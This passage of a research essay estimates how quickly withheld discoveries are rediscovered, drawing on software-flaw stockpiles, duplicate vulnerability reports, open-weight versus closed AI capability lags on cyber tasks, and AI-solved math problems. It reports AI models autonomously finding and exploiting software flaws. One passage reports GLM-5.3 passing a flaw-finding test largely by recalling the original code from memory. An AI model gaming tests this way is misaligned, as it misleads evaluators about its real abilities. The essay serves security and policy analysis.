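These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. Ellis wrote that professional cryptographers normally reveal a secret only once there is clearly no further benefit in keeping it, which is often after somebody else has found it. He also took care not to mention any technique that wasn't already public. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to answer. If his team knew a stronger one, other researchers might still not have found it.

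A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The three cryptographic intervals with the clearest dates are 6.4, 3.4 and 16 years. If the rediscovery rate λ is constant, its best estimate is the number of rediscoveries divided by the total years of secrecy, 3 / 25.8, or about 0.12 a year, which gives a mean shelf life of 8.6 years. If the same organisations also had seven results that each stayed secret for twenty years and that nobody has rediscovered, the total becomes 165.8 years, λ falls to about 0.018 a year, and the mean rises to 55 years. The seven results are invented, and the true number could be none or seventy.

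As with Cavendish, the intervals could also be too long if a second finder kept quiet, which is more likely for codes than for most subjects. Any Soviet codemakers who thought of public-key encryption in 1972 would have had the same reasons as GCHQ to keep it secret. Correcting either error would require a full list of what an organisation knew, including the results that nobody else found. For software flaws, at least, researchers have seen something close to such a list.

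## Software flaws, where rediscovery has been timed

People have probably timed rediscovery more carefully for software flaws than for any other kind of finding. Many people search the same programs, and a flaw is specific enough that two finders can usually tell whether they have found the same one. Software makers credit whoever reports a flaw, so public records contain names and dates. Some finders keep flaws secret because governments will pay for a way into a computer that nobody else knows about. At least one group that did this let researchers see its list, including the flaws nobody else had found.

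### A private stockpile

The list came from a private research group that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY and treat as a stand-in for a national intelligence agency. It covers 207 exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into or control a computer. BUSBY collected them between 2002 and 2016, and they target products from 64 vendors. Ablon and Bogart tried to work out whether each flaw had become public by March 2016, and more than half had not.

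A flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average after BUSBY found it. The likely range for that average is 5.4 to 8.8 years, and individual flaws varied much more. A quarter were public within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5. If secrets come out at a constant rate, 63% come out before the mean, so a given secret would probably not last 6.9 years.

Secrecy ended in several ways. Often the maker learned of the flaw from somebody else and released a fix. Sometimes a person described the flaw on a mailing list, in a blog or in a book, occasionally without realising that it was a security weakness. Programmers also removed some flaws by accident when they rewrote the code around them, so those secrets lost most of their value although nobody had rediscovered them. A withheld result about nature can't be removed in this way.

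BUSBY bought about 4% of its flaws (about eight) from outsiders, and these lasted only 1.4 years on average. With so few flaws, their shorter life could be luck. It could also be that sellers offer the same flaw to several buyers, or that the flaws people sell are easier to find.

### Why 5.7% a year and 6.9 years don't match

Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of BUSBY's stockpile in a typical year. But the flaws' mean life of 6.9 years implies that, at a constant rate, outsiders should have found 13.5% a year.

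Ablon and Bogart explained the 5.7% figure in slides for a security conference. They divided the 14 years into one-year intervals. At the end of each interval, they calculated the share of the stockpile that had become public, removed those flaws, and added the rest to whatever BUSBY found next.

The median gives little weight to the years when outsiders found the most. The yearly share they found had a median of 5.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Since no share can fall below zero, outsiders must have found much more than 5.7% in some years. Yearly shares of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 25%, for example, have a median of 6% but a mean of 9.4%.

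The method also leaves many old flaws in the stockpile, and these become public more slowly than new ones. A flaw that BUSBY found in November had only a few weeks to become public before that year's count. Tracking dated flaws individually, which gave the 6.9-year figure, avoids both problems.

The 5.7% is therefore the more useful figure for an agency that wants to know how much of its whole collection it will lose next year, and the 6.9 years is more useful for a laboratory with one new finding. However, the constant-rate curve behind the 6.9 years overestimates how long flaws stay secret at first. It predicts that a quarter would be public after 2.0 years, but this actually took 1.5. The curve is much more accurate later on, predicting that the last quarter would survive beyond 9.6 years, compared with an actual 9.5.

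Ablon and Bogart repeated their count with 90-day intervals and found that a stockpile of flaws of mixed ages lost a median of 0.87% per interval. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, described this as the risk in the first ninety days. (The VEP, or Vulnerabilities Equities Process, is how US agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw.) For BUSBY's flaws, the risk in the first ninety days was probably nearer 5%, since BUSBY lost 20% of its flaws with known dates in their first year.

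### Flaws that people report

Most people who find a flaw tell the software's maker, and sometimes a second person reports it before the maker has announced a fix. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often this happened among more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and the encryption software OpenSSL. Nearly all the flaws were rated high or critical in severity, and 12.7% had at least one duplicate report from a different party.

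That figure comes from the revised edition of October 2017. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* quoted its 15% to 20% a year from the first edition, published in July. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017) announced in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had found two mistakes in that edition. According to the revision, they had trusted the label "duplicate" in Google's database for Chrome, but Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from one person. They rechecked the Chrome records by hand and kept only duplicates that came from two different parties.

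The measured rediscovery rate depends a good deal on the rule for accepting duplicates. In conference slides from before the revision, Herr, Ablon and colleagues reported duplicates for 108 of 1,739 Chrome flaws, or 6.2%. The revised edition has 195 of 1,798, or 10.8%. The totals are nearly the same, so most of the change presumably comes from which duplicates they accepted.

Herr and colleagues counted Google's testing system as a finder when an outsider reported the same flaw. They also counted two people as separate finders when both had used the same publicly available tool, which is the right choice for judging secrecy.

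Some flaws were rediscovered within weeks. A Chrome user who goes by SkyLined reported one on 3 February 2011, and David Westin of Microsoft found it independently by 14 February. SkyLined rediscovered another flaw ten days after David Warren of the CERT security centre. Google found a third on 17 January 2015, and an outside group reported it on 5 February. Herr and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the gaps may not be typical. However, more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report.

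The count also misses some rediscoveries. One outsider reported a Chrome flaw on 21 March 2012, and another reported it a week later. A Google employee then noted that Google had found it too. Without the second outside report, Herr and colleagues would not have counted the flaw as rediscovered, even though Google and the first outsider had both found it.

Earlier estimates were lower. In 2005 Andy Ozment counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for which the company credited more than one party. According to Herr and colleagues, he found a rate of just under 8%. In 2013 Matthew Finifter and colleagues estimated 4.6% for Chrome.

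| Flaws | What counts as a rediscovery | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's stockpile, 2002–2016 (Ablon and Bogart) | An outsider makes the flaw public | 5.7% in a typical year, 40% over the whole 14 years |
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | Microsoft credits two parties | Just under 8% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 (Herr and colleagues) | A second party reports it before the public notice | 10.8% |
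| Firefox (Herr and colleagues) | The same | 14% |
| Android, 2015–2016 (Herr and colleagues) | The same | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (Herr and colleagues) | OpenSSL credits two parties | 3.4% |

### Why the estimates differ

The 12.7% and 5.7% figures can't be compared directly because they cover very different lengths of time. BUSBY's 5.7% is for a year. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the public notice, often within weeks or months, because after that there is little reason to report the flaw again. They treat their figures as yearly rates when comparing them with Ablon and Bogart's, which probably understates how quickly people were rediscovering flaws.

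A rough correction for Chrome suggests that its flaws were rediscovered roughly two to four times as fast as BUSBY's. Chrome took a median of 50 days to fix outside reports between 2020 and 2023, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on AI and software flaws that has not yet been peer-reviewed. If the average wait was similar in the earlier data, 10.8% rediscovery in 50 days corresponds to a λ of about 0.8 a year. If the public notice took twice as long, λ is about 0.4. BUSBY's flaws had a λ of about 0.23 in their first year.

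That large gap isn't surprising. Many people search Chrome for flaws, some for rewards, whereas BUSBY's flaws were spread across dozens of vendors. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits also look for different flaws and use different techniques. Automatic testing, which feeds a program junk data until it crashes, often finds different flaws than a person reading the code does.

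The figure for OpenSSL may be low partly because the project's records don't mark duplicates, so Herr and colleagues could count only flaws for which it had credited two parties. They found two such flaws among 57, and with so few cases, chance could also explain part of the gap between OpenSSL and Chrome. Ozment's figure may also be too low, because a bulletin might not credit everyone who had found a flaw.

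None of these figures measures how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what a government with a stockpile worries about most. Clary points out that Ablon and Bogart's figures could overstate that risk if rival agencies search different software. The figures could also understate it, because an agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves no record of finding it.

The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which leaked flaws that the NSA had been holding. Of five serious flaws in the leak, according to Herr and colleagues, somebody else had already found one in use, and the software's maker had fixed it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism about the figure, and nobody outside the NSA knows what part of its collection the five came from.

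### Duplicate reports in 2026

In the spring of 2026, developers of widely used free software debated embargoes in a security mailing list thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) An embargo is an agreed period in which the finder and the maker keep a reported flaw private while the maker fixes it. It makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. One contributor, Jacob Bachmeyer, thought that anyone who asked an LLM a similar question would get a similar result, so people should treat any flaw found with an LLM as already public.

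Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells Linux software, replied that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws before the embargoes ended. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) wrote that developers of the kernel, the core of Linux, were receiving duplicate reports from different groups within a few days, before they could merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, came closest to giving a rate, writing that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" were reported more than once.

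If a third of the valid flaws reported to Samba are reported more than once, the chance that any one reporter shares a discovery is higher than a third. Suppose Samba receives reports of thirty valid flaws, and ten of them are reported twice. Twenty of the forty reports then concern a flaw that someone else also reported, so half the reporters share their discovery. The same effect applies to finders in general.

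Bagnall added that the invalid reports all seemed to be invalid in different ways. Apparently no two people sent Samba the same false alarm, although AI models often make the same mistakes on set questions. A developer who receives two matching reports can therefore be fairly sure the flaw is real.

Bagnall's figure of one third can be compared with the 12.7% in Herr and colleagues' 2017 sample. If Samba's flaws stay open to duplicate reports for about as long as the flaws in that sample, λ is now about three times as high. The comparison is loose because Samba wasn't in the sample and Bagnall was giving an impression.

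The maintainers of the Linux kernel now ask people to treat any bug found with an LLM as public. Lbath and colleagues also describe a case from October in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within six weeks. Attackers tried to use the flaw before the embargo ended. They may have found it themselves, which would count as rediscovery and make at least four finders, or they may have learned of it from someone who already knew about it.

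### More people finding flaws

Duplicates would become more common if more people were finding flaws, and public records show that more people are. CVE, the main public list of software flaws, credited 10,326 distinct finders between January and October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues, who counted them, found that 70% of the credits went to people or groups the list had never credited before. That share had fallen every year since 2022, reaching 51% in 2025. They take the reversal as a sign that people without an established record can now find flaws.

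The count is incomplete because only 43% of the 2026 entries name a finder. A person who signs two reports differently might also count as two finders, though this could have happened in 2025 too.

AI's part in the increase is harder to measure. Entries that credit an AI system rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but that is under 3% of the total. Most entries don't mention any tool, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount.

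The number of flaws on the list rose too, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January, close to the 2025 average, to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, so the increase wasn't made up of trivial flaws.

These totals give a rough idea of how the rediscovery rate has changed. The number of flaws people find each month is the sum of the monthly rates for all the flaws still hidden. If the number of hidden flaws stayed about the same, their average λ must have risen roughly in proportion to the number found. BUSBY's flaws had an average λ of 0.145 and a median life of 4.8 years. At 2.3 times that rate, the average increase for 2026, the median falls to 2.1 years. At October's rate, nearly four times January's, it falls to about 15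 months.

A fourfold rise in nine months is a doubling about every four and a half months, close to the faster of the two growth rates assumed earlier for illustration. But one good year for flaw-finders is thin evidence for a trend, and several things could make the increase in λ look bigger than it was. There may be more new code with new flaws, organisations may have begun listing flaws they used to fix without telling anyone, and October may turn out to be unusual.

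BUSBY's record suggested that a flaw that had already lasted for years was relatively safe from rediscovery, but that may no longer hold. Between July and October 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that rise followed the rise in all flaws, but the share of old ones also grew, by 6 to 9 percentage points.

Software owners do much of the extra searching. Listings that vendors and projects issue for their own products rose 2.8 times, while those from outside bodies such as reward programmes rose 1.6 times. A second finder who owns the code will normally fix the flaw, which is about the best outcome rediscovery can have. The lock's manufacturer could do the same if it used an AI system to check its own products, but many hazardous scientific findings have no owner who could fix anything.

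### Reasons for doubt

Not everyone in the mailing-list thread was seeing duplicates. ROI AI (2026), a company that reports flaws, wrote that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and that nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. If half of all valid reports to that project were duplicated, the chance of seeing no duplicates among twelve would be about 1 in 4,000. So that project's rate was probably well below Samba's, or nobody had told the company about its duplicates, since developers have little reason to write back to the first reporter when a second one turns up.

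A dozen reports can't rule out very much, though. If 22% of the reports to a project had duplicates, a high rate by 2017 standards, one in twenty people who sent twelve reports would still see no duplicates. ROI AI also has a commercial interest in projects welcoming reports like its own, just as overworked developers have an interest in being able to drop embargoes.

The developers' figures are impressions. Bagnall wrote "maybe a third" in an email, without saying how many flaws he had in mind or over what period. The figures may also be skewed, because developers flooded with reports write to mailing lists about it, while projects with no duplicates have no reason to. A proper rate would need a list of every valid report to a sample of projects, with dates and finders, like the one Herr and colleagues assembled for 2017. Tests in which rival AI models search the same code, like the one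 by Kim and colleagues, avoid some of these problems.

Attackers don't yet seem to be rediscovering flaws much more often. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of appearing on the CVE list. In every year from 2022 to 2026, between 24% and 30% of these were in the catalogue on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, with no trend. That share should have risen if attackers were finding many more flaws themselves. But the 2026 figures stop in mid-July, and the catalogue misses attacks that nobody notices.

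Duplicate discoveries also cluster in popular code. Samba and the Linux kernel are obvious places to try a new tool, and two-thirds of the increase in listed flaws came through six organisations, including Microsoft, Oracle, Chrome and the Linux kernel. A withheld flaw in an obscure factory controller might still stay secret for years, because few people are looking there. Cheap AI searches could change that by making unpromising software worth searching. It isn't clear from the evidence on old flaws whether this has started, because Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code for most of the kernel's entries but only 2% to 3% of the others.

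## How long rivals take to reach the same capability

If finding a software flaw or hazardous scientific result requires a certain level of ability, rival AI models cannot find it until one of them reaches that level. The *capability lag* is the time between the first AI system able to do something and the first rival, public or open-weight system able to do it.

During the lag, rival models contribute nothing to the rediscovery rate λ. If the lag is L and λ is constant afterwards, the median shelf life is L + 0.693/λ. The formula leaves out people who rediscover the finding without a model, and they can shorten this time. With a six-month lag and a λ of 2 a year, the median is about ten months, and the lag accounts for more than half of it. If λ is only 0.06 a year, the invented rate for the lock trick, the median is about twelve years and the lag makes little difference. The lag therefore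 matters most for findings that people will look for as soon as their tools allow.

The leading companies often have equally capable models, so they can't rely on a lead over each other to keep a finding secret. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155.3 on the index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each score, which is several points. A finding that required the full ability of Opus 4.6 was therefore probably within reach of an OpenAI model on the day Opus came out, though equally capable models may not find the same things.

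The lag also starts when the first capable system exists, which may be well before that system produces the finding. If a laboratory has used a model since May, finds the lock trick with it in September, and a rival matches the model in October, the lag is five months but the laboratory gets only one month of protection.

### Lags measured with tests

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the release dates are public. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the first five months of the year and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average.

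The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch resampled its test results many times and treated the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. A stricter rule, which required a higher score outright, raised the average lag to six months. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older, scored 153.5. Their uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the 5% rule may count them as level, but the stricter rule doesn't. The 5% rule is more useful to anyone guarding a secret because it gives the earliest date at which a rival may have caught up.

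Estimates like these describe only levels that open-weight models have already reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports, using a different index, that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long open-weight models would take to reach 60. A laboratory's newest findings will often come from its newest model, so the lag it needs to know usually cannot be measured yet.

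Public tests probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions that this estimate may be too high, because private testers often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may run the open-weight models in a degraded form.

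*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers tests of two open-weight models on attacking computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The institute also ran the models in simulated company networks, where one attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of one released seven months earlier. The institute trusts the network results less because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

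The institute calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders. It found that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, whereas Epoch found that the gap was slightly wider in 2026 than its three-month average for 2023 to 2025. The two may disagree because the institute studied cyber tasks and Epoch studied general ability. The changes are also small enough that differences in method could explain them.

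When the lag ends, attempts can also become much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a searcher could make about 45 attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with the other, though extra attempts by a weak model may add little, as they did in the search by Kim and colleagues.

### Lags measured from documented discoveries

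Lbath and colleagues measured the lag using work on real software. They dated the first published evidence that an AI system could find flaws without human help, then the first such evidence for a system anyone could sign up for and for an open-weight one. They did this for both "capable" systems, which are right most of the time, and "expert" systems, which are right about as often as a human expert.

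Public systems became capable at finding flaws 5.0 months after the first system did, and reached expert level 8.9 months after the first. Open-weight systems took 9.9 and 13.7 months, respectively. Some of these figures depend on very few sources. The 8.9-month lag could shrink to 0.2 months if Lbath and colleagues set aside the earliest source at either end.

They describe the figures as upper bounds, because people can use a model for some time before anyone publishes evidence of what it can do. The first capable open-weight system, documented in April 2026, used Kimi K2.5, which had been available since late January. The first expert one, documented in October, used DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had been available since April. Measuring to the models' release dates, as listed by Epoch AI, shortens both lags to seven or eight months. But the systems that set the starting dates had presumably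 also been working before anyone described them, and correcting for that would lengthen the lags again.

Lbath and colleagues also compared scores on twelve security benchmarks, and there open-weight models reached the level of closed ones about eight months later.

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many general tests | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
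| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | 8 months (range 5.4 to 10.0) |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented capable system | 9.9 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented expert system | 13.7 months |

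### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated, working attacks on software from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to selected partners, so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had similar models. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic's partners got access. Anthropic's own head start was somewhat longer, since it must have had the model before announcing it.

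Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic used ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%).

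Chance could easily produce a difference of six successes. If the attempts were independent, GLM-5.3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about six percentage points below Mythos Preview's to three points above it. Attempts at the same flaw probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real range is wider.

Anthropic made one of the models and competes with Z.ai, which made the other. It was also arguing that Z.ai had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which gave it a reason to find GLM-5.3 impressive, although near-parity does not make its own model look good. Outside estimates vary. According to Lbath and colleagues, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind on cyber tests.

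Rediscovering a flaw requires finding it, but CAISI describes ExploitBench as a test of building an attack when the model already has the flaw. Equal scores therefore don't show that the two models are equally good at finding flaws. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws and found several, in a browser and in other software. But people took part in that search, and Kumari gives no comparable count for Mythos Preview.

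Z.ai had also caught up with a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified. By those figures, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Anthropic reported 12% for GLM-5.3 on the same test, so the two companies must have run or scored it differently. On a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, Z.ai claimed a slight lead over Mythos 5, 84.5% to 83.8%. Even within one field, a rival may match the leader at finding flaws but be well behind at exploiting them. For a withheld finding, the lag in finding matters more, because a rival laboratory that reaches the result has rediscovered it whether or not its model can exploit it.

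### From test scores to discoveries

A model can also pass a test by recalling code from its training data. The security company Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what someone has changed, but it can't recall a withheld finding that was never in its training data. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so recall inflates scores for both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is unclear.

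The gap between open-weight and closed models is larger on longer tasks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In separate evaluations, leading closed models completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scenarios may not have been equally hard, but the difference is large. A finding that requires many dependent steps may well stay out of reach of open-weight models for longer than short tests suggest.

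Tests also supply the question, so they don't measure how many people would think to ask it. Two models that match on a test probably have a similar chance of success per attempt. But even when an open-weight model puts a capability within almost anyone's reach, the share of people who look in the right place may be tiny.

For software in late 2026, the evidence best supports a lag of six to eight months for open-weight models. Four months is the safer assumption for a laboratory that would suffer badly from being wrong. Documented discoveries suggest longer lags, but they leave out flaws that someone found and kept quiet about.

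### Specialised scientific predictors

The measured lags are for general-purpose models, which learn from much the same public text. A specialised scientific predictor could keep its lead longer if it learned from data that nobody else has. Suppose the lock trick emerged only because a company's system had learned from 40,000 unpublished wear tests done over five years. A rival with the same number of test machines would need five years to collect as many results, however good its model was. Bengio's scientific predictor would learn from the results of the experiments it proposes, so such a lead could grow with use.

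Z.ai's progress shows how much faster a rival can advance when feedback is easy to get. The company told Reuters that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its cyber abilities through further training on longer and more varied tasks. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2. In a difficult internal Anthropic test, it took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 had failed at all of them (Kumari's report). A program can check a model's attempts at such tasks, so a developer with enough computing power can give the model a great deal of practice, whereas a chemist has to make a substance to test it. Lags in software are therefore probably shorter than in most of science.

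Private data can suddenly stop being an advantage, though. A rival with ten times as many test machines could repeat the 40,000 wear tests in six months. Another company might publish a similar collection, or a better model might need far fewer results to see the same pattern. Some fields require researchers to share their data, as structural biology does through the Protein Data Bank, so training a predictor on those structures would give a developer no lead. A rival's own specialised data can also help it catch up. The Standard reports that the Chinese security company 360 claimed in June to have matched Mythos by combining AI models with its own security data and automated tools. Nobody had verified that claim either, but if it is true, 360 caught up in about two months.

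There seems to be no published estimate of the capability lag for biology or chemistry models. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and Epoch AI's general index averages over many subjects. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, where open-weight models trail by about seven months, but that task is hardly closer to chemistry than software is. A fair test in biology or chemistry would need results that a laboratory has confirmed but nobody has published, and those are slow and expensive to produce.

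A laboratory can at least measure the lag for a finding it has withheld. It can ask its own older models the question that produced the finding. If last year's model also gives the answer, rivals have probably had the necessary ability for some time, and the lag offers no protection. The laboratory can then ask each new open-weight model the same question on an offline machine. It can't safely ask a rival company's closed model, because the question could show the rival where to look. This method will tend to underestimate the lag, because rivals would first have to think of the question.

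## Whether equally capable AI systems find the same things

Once a rival has closed the capability lag, it rediscovers a withheld finding only if someone asks its model the right question and the model gives the same answer. Suppose any good model would mention the lock trick in 80% of its answers about wear in small metal parts, but only one company in fifty ever asks about such wear. A given company then has a 1.6% chance of finding the trick, and a perfect model would raise that only to 2%. In λ ≈ N × s × p, s accounts for whether the company asks the question, and p for whether the model gives the answer.

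Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers publish their unanswered questions and can check answers without a laboratory. Both of these things make rediscovery easier, so rediscovery rates are probably higher in mathematics than in most other sciences.

### Two proofs, three hours apart

In July 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted a proof about unclonable encryption. This kind of encryption uses quantum states so that nobody can turn an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read with the key. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, submitted a proof of the same result three hours and 18 minutes later. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, both papers credit the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released.

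Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it. Ananth and Sahai ran the model inside a UCLA system that helps models propose solutions and criticise them. Neither paper was public when a friend of Ragavan's, who is also Ananth's student, noticed the overlap. The groups started from the same question but had not shared their answers, so this counts as rediscovery even on a strict definition.

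If Ananth and Sahai had kept their proof secret, the result would still have come out that day. The discoveries may have been further apart than the submissions, but by no more than the few weeks since the talk. The modern version of the problem had been open since Broadbent and Lord introduced it in 2019, and Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before he gave it to the model.

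Ananth told the magazine that when someone now mentions an open problem, the first step is to see whether GPT solves it. Where researchers do this, they ask GPT nearly every question raised in a talk, and s is close to its maximum.

The case is weaker evidence about whether AI systems find the same answers. Both groups used the same model, so the case can't show whether another company's model would have found the proof. People also heard about it only because two papers overlapped. Nobody has counted the researchers who gave the model an open problem that month and got nothing, or got a result that no one else has. The model also had help from the literature, since the construction it first gave Ananth was essentially one that Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her collaborators had published earlier in the year. The new part was the proof of its stronger security.

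### Asking about hundreds of problems at once

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public database of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind system called Aletheia worked through the 700 problems still listed as open between 2 and 9 December 2025. It produced 212 answers that might be right. Human graders checked them and found that 13 correctly answered the questions Erdős had meant to ask.

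Feng and colleagues starred five of the 13 results to show that other people had obtained them independently after the first evaluations and before the paper came out, around the end of January.

| What Aletheia did | Results | Starred |
|---|---|---|
| Solved a whole problem for the first time | 2 | 1 |
| Solved part of a problem for the first time | 3 | 0 |
| Worked out a solution that turned out to be in the literature | 3 | 2 |
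| Found that someone had already published a solution | 5 | 2 |

Finding a published solution only takes a literature search, so the last row is weak evidence about rediscovery. Of the eight results that Aletheia worked out itself, others reached three within about eight weeks. At a constant rate, the median time to rediscovery would be under three months. For the five new results alone, of which others reached one, the median would be nearly six months. Both estimates are based on a handful of cases.

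The problems were also easy. Feng and colleagues concluded that they had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty, and the starred new solution follows immediately from published results. Another starred problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. For that problem, a combination of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and a system from the company Harmonic found the same simple counterexample as Aletheia. So systems from different companies sometimes find the same answer, at least when the answer is simple.

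Some of that agreement may come from memory. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a solution from its training data without citing it. Two models trained on the same paper could agree without either having discovered anything. Like the code that GLM-5.3 recalled, such agreement doesn't help predict how long a withheld finding will stay secret.

Researchers have since given AI systems problems in larger batches. In *Bolzano* (2026), Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues extracted about 3,800 open problems from published papers and ran their open-source system on them without human guidance on individual problems. It solved about 200. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 families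 of results and that about half were unverified at release. At this scale, someone will sooner or later include any published problem in a batch, even if nobody thinks that problem is promising.

### When only one system gets there

A question that has already been written down can still be hard to answer. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

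Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts under looser conditions. It solved the same two conjectures in ten attempts out of ten. It solved three others in four attempts out of ten, and 172 attempts on 56 more conjectures produced nothing. The four other models had each tried the two conjectures that Astra always solved once, and failed all eight times. A result can therefore be almost certain to recur for anyone with a particular model and be out of reach for everyone else.

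The comparison is probably better evidence about unequal models than about equal ones, since GPT-6 Astra was the newest of the five. Requiring a formal proof may also have hidden some successes, because a model can have the right argument and fail to write it in Lean. A laboratory's ability to keep a finding secret depends on who has access to the model. Before release, only the developer and a few testers can repeat the result, but afterwards any customer can do so for a few hundred dollars.

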